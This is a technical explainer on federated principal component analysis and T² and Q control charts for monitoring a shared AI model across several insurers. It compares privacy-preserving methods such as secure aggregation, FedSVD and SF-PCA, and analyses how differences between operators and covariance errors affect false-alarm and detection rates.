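For 50 metrics, each operator sends one count, 50 means and 1,275 variances and covariances, which take about 11 kilobytes however many windows the operator has. But the summary of a short baseline can disclose the windows themselves. With only two windows, the mean and covariance are enough to reconstruct both. *Federated KPI Aggregation with Local Privacy Constraints and Coordinated OLAP Roll-Ups* (2026) notes that, for business statistics too, keeping records local doesn't prevent disclosure when a site's groups are small, so sites commonly set a minimum group size.

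### A test with ten sites

In *Theoretically optimal distributed anomaly detection* (2009), Lazarevic, Srivastava and colleagues applied this method to T² and Q. Each site sent its mean and covariance to all the others, then computed the joint model itself. In the main test, ten sites each had about 20,000 simulated cases with 30 variables, and there were about 200 anomalies in total.

When all sites had the same distribution, the anomalies lay close to the leading components. T² separated them perfectly from normal cases, and Q did less well. In a second version, the sites had different distributions and the anomalies were more visible in the residual subspace, so Q did better. The researchers also split each of four public datasets into ten parts. Q was better at finding network intrusions and anomalies in mammography data, and T² was better on the other two datasets. They recommend using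 both statistics.

The distributed results matched the central ones exactly in all cases. The formula guarantees this for any data, normal or not, so the experiments mainly confirm that the software worked and provide less evidence about alarms in practice. Lazarevic and colleagues plotted detection rates against false-alarm rates for a range of limits, but did not report whether a limit set for a 1% false-alarm rate produced that rate.

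### Hiding each operator's summaries

An insurer may not want a competitor to know its refusal rate or how many of its conversations involve complaints. *Secure aggregation* reveals only the total over all operators. In a simple version, every pair of operators agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its contribution and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose insurers A, B and C want to add their numbers, which are 12, 7 and 9. Each pair agrees on a random number: A and B choose 50, A and C choose 31, and B and C choose 18. A sends the server 12 + 50 + 31 = 93, B sends 7 − 50 + 18 = −25, and C sends 9 − 31 − 18 = −40. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 28, without learning any of the three original numbers. Real protocols draw the random numbers from a range so large that the server can't infer anything about an original number from its masked value.

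For PCA, each operator masks its number of windows, the sum of its behaviour vectors x, and the sum of the products xxᵀ. From the totals, the server calculates

S = (Σxxᵀ − n mmᵀ) / (n − 1)

which equals the earlier formula. To avoid rounding errors from subtracting two large numbers, the operators can first subtract an agreed reference value from each metric, such as 210 tokens from answer length.

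The method needs at least three operators. With only two, each could subtract its own contribution from the total to obtain the other's. In a larger group, all but one of the operators could pool their contributions and obtain the remaining operator's in the same way.

### Masking the data

*Practical Lossless Federated Singular Vector Decomposition over Billion-Scale Data* (Chai, Wang and colleagues, 2021) presents FedSVD, which hides the whole data table with random rotations. The method uses the singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors a table X as UΣVᵀ. If the columns of X have mean zero, the columns of V are the principal components, and the squared diagonal entries of Σ, divided by n − 1, are the eigenvalues.

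An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a cloud of points without changing its shape. If P and Q are both orthogonal (Q here is a mask and not the chart statistic), then

PXQ = (PU)Σ(VᵀQ)

The right-hand side is the singular value decomposition of the masked table, with the same Σ as before. Operators with the same variables would proceed as follows:

1. A trusted authority creates P and Q. It sends Q to every operator, along with the columns of P that match that operator's rows.
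2. Each operator multiplies its own table by its parts of the masks. Secure aggregation adds the results, so the server receives only PXQ.
3. The server decomposes PXQ and returns the masked components.
4. The operators multiply these by Q, which removes the mask.

The server must also return Σ, which T² requires. In tests on four datasets, the components differed from those of ordinary PCA by about 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Finding five components in a table of 100 billion numbers took 32 hours, whereas a method that computes on encrypted data took 53 hours for a table of two million numbers.

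FedSVD protects the data only if the server does not collude with any operator. If the authority or a data holder gives its keys to the server, the server may be able to remove the masks (Nguyen Duy and Nikzad-Langerodi, 2024, *P3LS*). Chai and colleagues tested an attack that does not use leaked keys. They build the masks from small blocks to save computing time. With blocks of 10 rows, the attacker's reconstruction of handwritten digits had a correlation of 0.32 with the originals, compared with 0.13 for random values. With blocks of 1,000, the attack did no better than random. In a table with 50 metrics, the mask on the metric side can be at most 50 by 50, and the tests do not show how safe that is.

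### Computing on encrypted data

*Scalable and Privacy-Preserving Federated Principal Component Analysis* (Froelicher, Cho and colleagues, 2023) describes SF-PCA, a method that requires neither a trusted authority nor a trusted server. It uses *homomorphic encryption*, which allows computers to add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The parties split the decryption key, so all of them have to cooperate to decrypt anything. If everyone follows the protocol, the other parties learn nothing about one party's data beyond what the final result implies, even if they all collude.

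The parties start with a few random directions and repeatedly multiply them by the covariance matrix, which turns them towards the leading components. Each party does most of the computation on its own unencrypted table and encrypts only the small intermediate results it shares. Six parties with 60,000 images of 760 variables each took 2.2 hours to find five components. Each party has to send about 3.8 gigabytes for any table with up to 8,192 variables, so an insurer with 50 metrics would send several hundred thousand times as much data as it would with plain summaries.

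SF-PCA's components had correlations above 0.9 with those of an ordinary PCA. The remaining error moves some retained variance into the residuals, and how much it moves determines whether the components are accurate enough for a Q chart. Jackson and Mudholkar's Q limit requires the residual eigenvalues, which SF-PCA doesn't provide because it finds only the leading components. The operators can instead use Box's approximation, which requires only the sums of Q and Q² over the baseline windows.

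### Merging local models

Each operator can instead run its own PCA and send only its leading components. The server computes the projection matrix VVᵀ for each operator, where the columns of V are that operator's components, then averages these matrices and takes the leading eigenvectors of the average. It doesn't average the components directly because a component and its negative describe the same direction but would cancel, whereas both give the same projection matrix. *Distributed Estimation of Principal Eigenspaces* (2017) is an early analysis of this approach.

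With 50 metrics and two components, each operator sends only 100 numbers. But the server has access to every operator's components, and the merged model differs from the model that would be fitted to the pooled data. Froelicher and colleagues tested a related method that combines the operators' local decompositions. The correlation with the correct components was below 0.75 for both the images and a lung cancer dataset, even though the data had been divided among the parties at random. Computing T² requires another round of exchange, in which the operators add up the variances of their scores.

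When operators have few windows and many metrics, part of the error is systematic because random variation rotates each local component away from the true one. *Debiased distributed PCA under high dimensional spiked model* (2025) corrects for this by giving the local projections different weights. Its theory applies as the number of data holders grows towards infinity, so it provides little assurance when there are only five insurers.

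### Fitting in repeated rounds

Parties can also fit the joint model through many rounds of small corrections. *Federated PCA on Grassmann Manifold for Anomaly Detection in IoT Networks* (Nguyen, He and colleagues, 2022) looks for the subspace with the smallest total squared residual over all parties, as ordinary PCA does. In each round, a coordinator sends out the joint components. Each party adjusts its copy to fit its data better, with a penalty for moving too far from the joint version, and sends the copy back. The coordinator then averages the copies to get the joint components for the next round.

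The *Grassmann manifold* is the set of all subspaces with a given number of dimensions. Searching within it keeps the components perpendicular and of unit length. The method detects intrusions in networks of connected devices by comparing each record's squared residual, Q, with a threshold, and doesn't use T².

In *Federated PCA on Grassmann Manifold for IoT Anomaly Detection* (2024), Nguyen, Le and colleagues let some devices miss a round. They prove that the method converges to a stationary point, where small adjustments no longer help, but which may not be the best solution. Its penalty also needs tuning. *Federated Structured Sparse PCA for Anomaly Detection in IoT Networks* (2025) adds a preference for components with few nonzero entries, which moves the model further from ordinary PCA.

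### Choosing a method

| Method | What others see | Trust required | Published or estimated cost | Same as merged data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain summaries | Each operator's mean and covariance | Everyone who receives the summaries | 11 kilobytes per operator for 50 metrics | Yes |
| Secure aggregation | Only the totals | The other operators do not all collude | Slightly more than plain summaries | Yes |
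| FedSVD | A masked table and the eigenvalues | The authority, and no operator that helps the server | 32 hours for 100 billion numbers | Yes |
| SF-PCA | Only the final result | All parties follow the protocol, but they may collude | 2.2 hours for 60,000 images; gigabytes of traffic | Nearly |
| Averaged subspaces | Each operator's components | The server | 100 numbers per operator for 50 metrics | No |
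| Repeated rounds | Each operator's components in every round | The coordinator | Many rounds of exchange | Only if the search finds the best solution |

For five insurers with 50 metrics, secure aggregation is the best choice because it is exact and simple and takes little computation. FedSVD is more useful when tables have many thousands of columns, which would make the covariance matrix too large to send, or when operators hold different metrics for the same cases.

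### FedMSPC, the closest published system

*Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (Nguyen Duy, Gabauer and Nikzad-Langerodi, 2022) combines FedSVD with T² and Q charts. The system is for companies in a production chain. Each company records different measurements of the same product, so the data have a same-cases split.

The companies fit the model with FedSVD's masks. Each receives the eigenvalues and the entries of the components that belong to its own variables, but not the entries for the others. No company can therefore score a new product alone:

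1. Each company multiplies its measurements by its own part of the components, which gives partial scores.
2. It multiplies these by a random number that all companies share, and sends them to the server.
3. The server adds the partial scores. The companies divide the sum by the random number to get the full scores, from which they calculate T².
4. Each company uses the full scores to calculate the residuals of its own variables. The server adds the companies' squared residuals in the same masked form to give Q.

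Every company learns that a product is faulty, but sees only how much its own variables contributed to the alarm. The masking in steps 2 and 4 is weak. If the server receives each company's contribution separately, the shared factor hides the sizes of the contributions but not their ratios, so the server can see whose variables fit worst. Secure aggregation would prevent this. The paper also describes its masking as differential privacy, but the method does not guarantee that, because the companies remove the masks completely.

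The paper's formulas for T² and its control limit both contain errors. The paper divides squared scores by squared singular values instead of the eigenvalues, λ = σ²/(n − 1), which makes T² 487 times too small with 488 baseline cases. The formula for the limit has k − n in the denominator instead of n − k, which makes the limit negative, and it omits the allowance for error in the baseline mean. The correct limit for a new case is the F-based one given earlier.

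A negative limit would have flagged every case. Some cases were not flagged, so the software must have used a different formula. If the software did contain the scaling error, almost all alarms must have come from Q.

The first test used SECOM, a public dataset from semiconductor manufacturing. The researchers selected 38 variables and assigned 21 to one imaginary company and 17 to another. They fitted the models to 488 normal cases and tested them on 74 normal and 48 faulty ones:

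| Model | Faults detected | Normal cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Central PCA | 19 of 48 (40%) | 19 of 74 (26%) |
| Federated PCA | 19 of 48 (40%) | 19 of 74 (26%) |
| Separate models, alarm from either | 14 of 48 (29%) | 21 of 74 (28%) |

The federated and central results agree, as they must mathematically. Nguyen Duy and colleagues conclude that joint modelling detects faults better, but the evidence is weak. The separate models were useless because they flagged faulty and normal cases at almost the same rate. The joint model did a little better, flagging 40% of faulty cases and 26% of normal ones, but a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in ten. A false-alarm rate of 26% would also be far too high for daily use.

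In one case, the joint model flagged a faulty product that neither company's own model flagged, apparently because the fault involved a combination of variables from both companies. For another product, the separate models attributed much of the fault to the second company, while the joint model attributed most of it to the first.

The second dataset, ST-AWFD, contains production runs with 20 variables measured at 110 time points. Treating each variable at each time point as a separate column gives 2,200 columns, but the baseline had only 482 runs. The formula for the Q limit produced many false alarms in all models, as it tends to with so many columns and so few runs. The researchers replaced this limit with one they tuned on 83 normal and 159 faulty runs.

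With the tuned limit, the federated and central models detected all 159 faults in the test data and flagged none of the 83 normal runs. The separate models also detected every fault but flagged nine normal runs. The statistics could therefore separate faults from normal runs, but these results don't show that the limits would have worked without labelled faults.

### What carries over to AI operators

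Insurers that run the same AI model and measure the same metrics can use a much simpler method than FedMSPC. They can fit the joint PCA model from shared sums, and each can then calculate T² and Q for its own windows without further exchange. Each insurer also receives the full components, so it can see which of its metrics caused an alarm.

FedMSPC suits an AI provider and an insurer that hold different data about the same cases, where the provider has data on computing load and the insurer has data on complaints. A joint chart could detect a day when complaints are high relative to the load. The two would have to exchange partial scores for every window, and someone other than the provider should run the server. With only two parties, though, the provider can work out the insurer's partial scores by subtracting its own from the total. Each party could still keep its own variables' contributions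 private.

T² and Q are not designed for an insurer that mainly wants to predict one outcome, such as complaints. Nguyen Duy and Nikzad-Langerodi extend the masking to partial least squares, a regression method that finds the combinations of variables most closely related to an outcome. Their federated version gave the same results as the central one on simulated data.

Federated PCA also matches central PCA on AI data, because their agreement is a mathematical identity, but the detection and false-alarm rates from semiconductor plants do not carry over to AI data.

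### No direct test so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have used T² and Q charts on a deployed AI model at several operators. Some studies cover parts of this combination. The system in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* monitors a live language-model service, but for one organisation and without PCA. *A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (2026) uses a smoothed T² chart with an empirical limit to decide when to retrain a model of a manufacturing process, but only at one site.

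*Agent-Based Output Drift Detection for Breast Cancer Response Prediction* (Rafael-Palou, Munuera and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study of several sites. The researchers simulated four clinics that use the same model to predict whether chemotherapy will eliminate a patient's tumour. At each clinic, a program compared the distribution of the predicted probabilities with a reference sample. The researchers added artificial drift to real predictions. A single monitor for all clinics detected 55% of the drifting batches and flagged 7% of the unchanged ones, while separate monitors with each clinic's own reference detected 86% and flagged 14%. The monitors tracked only one number per patient, and the smallest reference sample contained 11 patients, so the study provides little evidence about joint charts of many metrics.

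In *Certified Adaptive Refresh*, Dubey and Huo (2026) monitor a language-model service whose documents are split across several private collections. Each site scores a list of possible answers using its own documents and sends only compressed scores to a hub. The hub returns a set of likely answers and later receives feedback on whether the set included the correct one. A running total of evidence rises with each miss and falls with each success, and the hub raises an alarm when the total reaches a preset level.

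The method limits the probability of any false alarm during the deployment (here to 5%), whereas an ordinary control chart will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough. In tests that replayed a Qwen2.5 model's scores on exam questions, it raised an alarm in all 210 runs with a harmful change and in none of the 222 runs without one. But it needs the correct answers, tracks only the miss rate, and does not guarantee privacy.

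## How differences between operators change false alarms and detection

Exact federated PCA produces the same T² and Q charts as merging all the operators' data. Merged data can still be a poor baseline, because operators differ in their average behaviour, in how much it varies from day to day, and in which metrics move together. Operators can correct for different averages and amounts of variation while still sharing one model, but different correlations are harder to deal with.

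### Variation within and between operators

The pooled covariance has two parts. For L operators with n windows in total, the *within-operator covariance* is

W = Σ(nₗ − 1)Sₗ / (n − L)

and the *between-operator covariance* is

B = Σnₗ(mₗ − m)(mₗ − m)ᵀ / n

With many windows, the pooled covariance is very nearly W + B, the sum of the within-operator and between-operator covariances. To compute W, each operator subtracts its own mean from its data and contributes only its number of windows and the sums of products of the centered values. Secure aggregation can add these, so no operator has to disclose its mean.

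The two insurers' answers averaged 210 and 220 tokens, and their correlations between answer length and list share were 0.60 and 0.75. The pooled correlation was only 0.44. The correlation from W was 0.66, which is closer to both insurers' values. The gap between the two averages accounts for 17% of the pooled variance in answer length.

### How pooling hides a local shift

In the example with four metrics, the components have variances of 2.5, 1.0, 0.3 and 0.2, and the model retains two of them. Suppose two operators with equally long baselines both have this within-operator covariance, but their means lie at +1 and −1 along component 3. One operator then normally has longer answers with more tool calls, and the other has more lists and citations. The difference between them adds 1.0 to the variance along component 3:

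| Component | Variance within operators | Pooled variance | Subspace using W | Subspace using pooled covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Retained | Retained |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Retained | Residual |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1.3 | Residual | Retained |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Residual | Residual |

If a fault moves the operator at −1 to +1, the other operator's normal position, its squared distance from the pooled model's common mean along component 3 stays at 1 and still contributes 1/1.3 = 0.8 to T². The distributions of T² and Q both stay the same, so these charts cannot detect the shift however long it lasts.

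If the operator subtracts its own mean and uses W, the same shift adds 2² = 4 to Q. The limit is 2.4, and each window has a more than 80% chance of raising an alarm.

Pooling also makes other faults harder to detect. Component 2 is now in the residual subspace, and its larger variance raises the Q limit from 2.4 to about 7. The day with a broken correlation, which had a Q of 3.1 in the original model, would raise no alarm at either operator. (Standardizing the metrics with pooled standard deviations would divide all the variances by 1.25 here, which does not affect these comparisons.)

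In this example, components 2 and 3 change places when the operators' means are more than 0.84 (about 1.5 within-operator standard deviations) from the common mean. A smaller difference, with means at +0.5 and −0.5, leaves component 3 in the residual subspace but raises the Q limit to almost 4.

A running average would instead give both operators false alarms most of the time, because each operator's mean always differs from the common mean. With a smoothing weight of 0.1, the MEWMA statistic for the two pooled components would average about 16 at both operators when nothing is wrong, above the usual 1% limit of 9.2 for two components.

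Subtracting local means hides any fault, such as wrong settings, that one insurer had throughout its baseline period. The insurers should therefore compare their means once, before monitoring begins. With 50 independent windows each, a gap of 2 along component 3 is about 18 standard errors, so it would be obvious. Someone would still have to find out whether a fault or a difference in customers caused it.

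### One limit for operators with unequal variation

Operators may have the same mean and still vary by different amounts. One common reason is that smaller operators have more sampling variation.

Suppose there is one residual direction, with a variance of 1 at operator A and 4 at operator B. If both have equally long baselines, the pooled variance is 2.5 and the nominal 1% limit for Q is 2.5 × 6.63 = 16.6. That is 4.1 standard deviations from the mean at A but only 2.0 at B:

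| | Operator A (variance 1) | Operator B (variance 4) |
|---|---|---|
| False-alarm rate, common limit | 0.005% | 4.2% |
| False-alarm rate, own limits | 1% | 1% |
| Chance of detecting a shift of three of the operator's own standard deviations, common limit | 14% | 83% |
| The same chance, own limits | 66% | 66% |

With daily windows, operator A would get a false alarm about every 59 years and operator B about every 24 days. B's staff may stop taking the chart seriously, while A's may assume from the lack of alarms that nothing is wrong.

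Setting the common limit from held-out windows would still leave the operators with different false-alarm rates. The two rates above average 2.1%, so the operators would have to raise the limit to 21.7 to bring the average down to 1%. Operator B's false-alarm rate would then be 2%, and operator A's would be about 0.0003%.

Separate limits remove the inequality but require each operator to have enough windows to estimate its own. As a compromise, each operator can divide its Q by its own average baseline Q. If the distributions have similar shapes, the operators can then estimate a single limit together for the scaled statistic. An average is much easier to estimate than a 99th percentile. With 50 independent windows and one residual direction, the average has a standard error of about 20%, and an error of that size would change a 1% false-alarm rate to roughly 0.5% or 2%.

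### What small operators gain

Sharing helps most when an operator has few windows compared with the number of metrics. *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) uses the F-based T² limit for a single data holder. With 40 metrics, all 40 directions kept, and a baseline of 50 windows, the 1% limit is about 830, compared with 64 if the mean and covariance were known.

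Suppose 20 such operators share W but keep their own means. A new window's deviation from its operator's mean has covariance (1 + 1/nₗ)Σ, and W has ν = n − L degrees of freedom. The limit for k directions is then

T² limit = (1 + 1/nₗ) × [νk / (ν − k + 1)] × F(k, ν − k + 1)

Here nₗ is 50, n is 1,000 and ν is 980, so the limit is about 69. For a shift with a squared scaled distance of 40, the chance of detection in one window rises from about 10% to about 80%.

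Almost all of this gain comes from the shared covariance. If the operators also shared one mean, and their true means were equal, the limit would fall only slightly further, to 67. This benefit is small compared with the risk of hiding a local shift.

A new operator with only five windows gains even more, because it cannot compute the full T² alone. Using the other operators' covariance and its own mean, it could start monitoring with a limit of about 81. However, a mean based on five windows is still too uncertain for a MEWMA.

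If the model retains only two components, the T² limit improves much less, from 10.6 for one operator with 50 windows to 9.4 with 20 operators. Sharing then helps mainly by improving the estimates of the components and the residual variances. All these figures also assume that windows at different operators are independent.

### Testing whether the covariances are equal

The limit of 69 assumes that all 20 operators have the same true covariance. *Box's M test* compares the determinants of their estimated covariance matrices:

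M = (n − L) ln|W| − Σ(nₗ − 1) ln|Sₗ|

M is zero if all the estimated matrices are identical. If the true matrices are equal and the data are normal, then M, after a small correction, approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k(k + 1)(L − 1)/2 degrees of freedom. The test requires only a sum over operators, so it works with secure aggregation.

The two insurers' covariance matrices have determinants of 576 and 567, and the determinant of W is 592. M is 3.3, or 3.2 after the correction. Both values are below the 5% limit of 7.8 for three degrees of freedom, so the test does not reject equal covariances, even though the variances of answer length were 100 and 144.

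The test is unsuitable for 40 metrics and 50 windows per operator because it would have 15,580 degrees of freedom and the chi-square approximation would be poor. The operators can instead apply it to their scores on a few shared components. Heavy tails make the test reject equal covariances too often, and with very long baselines it also detects differences too small to matter.

A simpler check shows which operator differs and where. Each operator divides the variance of its scores on each component by the shared variance. With 50 independent windows, a ratio between about 0.64 and 1.43 is compatible with equal variances. Each operator should also compare its average Q on held-out windows with the average at the other operators. If an operator's score variances are close to the shared variances but its Q is high, the shared components probably miss a direction in which its metrics normally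 vary.

### Separating common and local components

Personalised PCA is designed for operators that share some patterns but not others. Shi and Al Kontar (2022), in *Personalized PCA*, describe each observation as the sum of movement along global components shared by all operators, movement along local components specific to one operator, and noise. The local components must be perpendicular to the global ones. The method looks for the components that minimise the total squared residual, with each operator's sum divided by its number of observations so that large operators do not dominate.

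The parties fit the model in repeated rounds:

1. Each party removes from its local components any part that lies along the current global ones.
2. It multiplies both sets of components by its own covariance matrix and adds a small multiple of the result to them. This turns them towards directions with more variance. It then makes them perpendicular unit vectors again.
3. It sends only its version of the global components to the server.
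4. The server averages these versions, makes the result perpendicular and returns it.

An operator would first subtract its own mean, because the paper's covariance formula does not do so and a difference in means could otherwise appear as a component. It could then compute T² from its global and local scores together, and Q from the residual. The algorithm finds subspaces in which the scores may be correlated, so T² requires their full covariance matrix.

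The method can separate global from local components only if the local components differ between parties. If every insurer had the same local component, that component would be global. Shi and Al Kontar measure the difference with θ, which is one minus the largest eigenvalue of the average local projection matrix. For two parties with one local component each, θ is the squared sine of half the angle between the components. In their opening illustration, θ is 0.127, so the components are about 42 degrees apart, and ordinary PCA on the pooled data finds a component that fits neither party.

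They prove that the average error falls in proportion to 1/n as the parties collect more data, and that it grows when θ is small. They conclude that parties with little data can estimate more accurately by using information from the others. But the average error is also of order 1/n when each party fits separately, so the proof alone does not show that a small party gains, though their experiments give better evidence that it does.

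In one simulation with 100 parties, half had 100 observations each and the others had only ten. The table shows the average squared residual for new data, which is the average Q of normal cases:

| Method | Parties with little data | Parties with more data |
|---|---|---|
| Separate PCA | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| PCA on pooled data | 2.07 | 2.10 |
| Merged local components | 1.91 | 1.88 |
| Personalised PCA | 1.68 | 1.52 |
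| True components | 1.50 | 1.50 |

In simulations, pooling was worse than working alone, even for parties with only ten observations. But the simulated parties differed greatly. In the basic design, local components had 100 times as much variance as global ones.

On real images, by contrast, pooled PCA achieved nearly all of personalised PCA's improvement over separate PCA. Shi and Al Kontar used handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, averaging 89 images each. The average test residual was 1.97 for separate PCA, 1.73 for pooled PCA and 1.70 for personalised PCA. On photographs divided among 20 parties, each with two types of object, the averages were 120.8, 115.4 and 115.3 respectively.

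Separate PCA had an average residual of 0.49 on its handwriting training images, a quarter of the average for new images, so a Q limit based on the training residuals would be far too low.

Choosing how many global and local components to use is difficult. In a noise-free simulation with one of each, the method still separated them when allowed up to three extra local components. With four extra, the estimate of θ fell from 0.19 to almost zero and the separation became unreliable. A single extra global component prevented exact separation. Shi and Al Kontar advise using few components while keeping the residual low and θ high. They suggest using the local components for anomaly detection, but their experiments measure residuals, not false alarms.

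*Heterogeneous Matrix Factorization* (Al Kontar, 2023) extends the separation to autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress their input and then approximately reconstruct it. Autoencoders can capture curved patterns that PCA misses.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything local | Other operators cannot distort the model | Short baselines give poor components and high limits | Operators with long baselines or unusual patterns |
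| Everything pooled | Uses all the data for every estimate | Hides local shifts and gives unequal false-alarm rates | Operators that are nearly identical |
| Shared components, local means and limits | Small operators get better components, and local shifts stay visible | Each operator needs enough windows for its own mean and limits | Operators with similar correlations but different averages or variation |
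| Personalised PCA | Allows some correlations to differ | More components to estimate, repeated rounds, and no false-alarm tests | Operators with long baselines and clearly different local patterns |

For five insurers that use the same model, shared components with local means and limits are the best starting point. This approach requires only one exact calculation of W and accounts for differences in average behaviour between insurers. Personalised PCA is worth trying if one insurer still has a high Q on normal days with the shared components.

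*GCA* (Park, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work similarly for autoencoders. A server groups compressed data from all parties and returns the group centres, and each party adjusts its own network towards them. Each party then sets its limit at a percentile of its own training errors, though held-out errors would be safer.

### Local and global limits in published tests

Published comparisons of local and global limits mainly use data from sensors, network traffic and payments, not from the behaviour of AI models. In *Enhanced Federated Anomaly Detection Through Autoencoders Using Summary Statistics-Based Thresholding*, Laridi, Palmer and Tam (2024) trained one autoencoder jointly and compared several ways to set the limit for its squared residual. They used space shuttle sensor data, card payments and forest data. In one test they divided each dataset evenly, and in another they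 gave six parties different kinds of normal data.

They report the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real (precision) with the share of anomalies detected (recall). A perfect detector scores 1. The table shows their own common limit and the best local method, both of which need labelled anomalies, and a simpler pair of limits based on the mean and standard deviation of the residuals:

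| Data | Parties' data | Common limit, labels needed | Local limits, labels needed | Common limit, no labels | Local limits, no labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | Similar | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Shuttle | Different | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Card payments | Similar | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Card payments | Different | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Forest | Similar | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
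| Forest | Different | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

An AI operator rarely has labelled faults, so limits set without labels are more relevant. Without labels, when the parties differed, local limits did better than the common limit on two datasets and slightly worse on the third. With labels, the common limit did slightly better in most tests, but local limits did better on the forest data when the parties differed. The scores do not show whether individual parties had equal false-alarm rates.

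Laridi and colleagues also used 20 summary statistics to predict which parties would do better with the common limit. Their predictions were 89% accurate when they divided the results at random, but only 68% accurate on a dataset that the prediction model had not seen. Half of the statistics for each party's own data described labelled anomalies, so an operator without labels could not use this method without changing it.

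The network tests by Nguyen and colleagues appear to support sharing more strongly. They divided normal traffic among 100 devices so that each had a different kind, then compared federated PCA with separate models. Federated PCA raised the F1 score from 0.70 to 0.88 on one dataset and from 0.64 to 0.94 on the other.

Precision, recall and the numbers of test records also determine the false-alarm rates, which are very high:

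| Dataset | Model | Attacks detected | Normal records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | Separate PCA | 60% | 27% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Federated PCA | 93% | 44% |
| TON-IoT | Separate PCA | 51% | 44% |
| TON-IoT | Federated PCA | 94% | 41% |

On the first dataset, part of the federated model's higher detection rate may come from a lower effective limit, since the model also flagged many more normal records. On the second dataset, the federated model was clearly better. But all models were tested on the same data, so each separate model was applied to traffic unlike anything its own device had produced, whereas an insurer's chart is applied only to that insurer's own windows. The researchers also used labelled attacks to help choose the limits.

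In *Energy-Efficient Hierarchical Federated Anomaly Detection for the Internet of Underwater Things*, Omeke, Mollel and colleagues (2026) recommend a separate 99th-percentile limit for each sensor when the sensors' data differ strongly. They used one common limit in their tests because it was simpler, and did not compare the two approaches.

One study compared jointly trained autoencoders with one trained on all the data in one place. On data from ten servers, the joint models had F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.80, and the central model scored 0.72. On data from a Mars rover, the central model was slightly better, at 0.88 compared with 0.87. The scoring method counts a whole anomaly as detected if the model detects any part of it, so these scores are higher than ordinary F1 scores. Exact PCA gives the same result whether it is trained jointly or centrally, but an autoencoder can give different results.

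### When an operator should not join

Different averages are not a reason to stay out, because each operator can subtract its own mean. Different amounts of variation are not a reason either if the operators keep separate limits. An operator should stay out if the shared components describe its normal behaviour worse than its own components do. It can test this before joining:

1. Fit its own model to the earlier part of its baseline. Fit the joint model to the same windows plus the other operators' data, with local means, the same scaling of the metrics and the same number of components.
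2. Calculate Q for its held-out windows under both models, and take the difference for each window.
3. Stay out if the joint model's average Q is higher by more than two standard errors of these differences. If neighbouring days are correlated, calculate the standard error from blocks of days.
4. If the result is unclear, join if its own baseline is short and stay out if it is long. With 40 metrics and 400 windows, an operator's own full T² limit is already about 73, so it has little left to gain.

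Under this rule, most parties in Shi and Al Kontar's simulation would have stayed out of the pooled model but could have joined personalised PCA. For the handwriting data, where separate models had the highest average Q, the rule would have favoured joining even the pooled model. The rule needs no examples of faults, but an operator with only a few windows cannot apply it reliably and should repeat the test as its baseline grows.

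An operator with unusually high variance also affects the others. Suppose four operators have a variance of 1 in a residual direction and a fifth has a variance of 4. If each contributes the same amount of baseline data, the shared variance is 1.6, and a common limit reduces the false-alarm rate of the first four from 1% to 0.11% and makes them less likely to detect a fault. The group should refit the model without each operator in turn. If leaving one out substantially changes the others' results, the group should ask that operator to keep its own limits or its own model.

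## What approximation and privacy noise do to the charts

Exact federated PCA adds no error, but operators may accept some error in the shared covariance matrix to send less data, or add noise to the matrix to protect the people whose data it summarizes. An error small enough to leave the main components almost unchanged can still make the Q limit unusable.

### From an error in the covariance to a false alarm

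Suppose the operators obtain Ŝ = S + E, where S is the correct covariance matrix and E is the error. The *spectral norm* ‖E‖₂ is the largest amount by which E changes the variance along any direction. The *Frobenius norm* ‖E‖F is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, in *In-Network PCA and Anomaly Detection* (2006), use three standard bounds for p metrics:

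- No eigenvalue moves by more than ‖E‖₂ (Weyl's theorem).
- The root-mean-square change in the eigenvalues is at most ‖E‖F/√p (Mirsky's theorem).
- If C and Ĉ are the correct and estimated projections onto the residual subspace, then ‖Ĉ − C‖F ≤ √2‖E‖F/ν. Here ν is the *eigengap*, the difference between the last retained eigenvalue and the first dropped one.

The bounds on the eigenvalues are absolute, so the same error is proportionally larger for small eigenvalues. In the insurer's model with four metrics, an error of 0.05 changes the largest eigenvalue, 2.5, by 2% and the smallest, 0.2, by 25%. The error can therefore distort the Q limit, which uses the small eigenvalues, more than T², which uses the large ones.

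The bound on the subspace grows as the eigengap shrinks. Suppose E consists of a false covariance of 0.1 between component 2, which the insurer retains, and component 3, which it drops. PCA then rotates the two components by an angle θ, where tan 2θ = 2 × 0.1/ν. The table compares the original model with one in which component 2 has a variance of only 0.4. Component 3 has a true variance of 0.3 in both.

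| Variance of component 2 | Eigengap | Rotation | Estimated variance along the dropped direction | Actual variance along it | False-alarm rate at a 1% Q limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 8° | 0.29 | 0.31 | 1.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 32° | 0.24 | 0.33 | 2.4% |

The estimated residual variance is too low because PCA drops the directions with the least variance in the faulty matrix, and this makes the control limit too low as well. The actual residual variance is higher because the rotated direction includes part of component 2, which raises Q. The low limit and the high Q both cause more false alarms.

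Federated methods that merge local results can cause larger rotations. Froelicher and colleagues found such methods less precise than their own encrypted PCA. If a merged model's first component had a correlation of 0.9 with the correct one and tilted towards component 3, the insurer's average Q on normal days would rise from 0.5 to 0.92. About 9% of normal windows would then exceed the 1% limit, even if the limit were correct.

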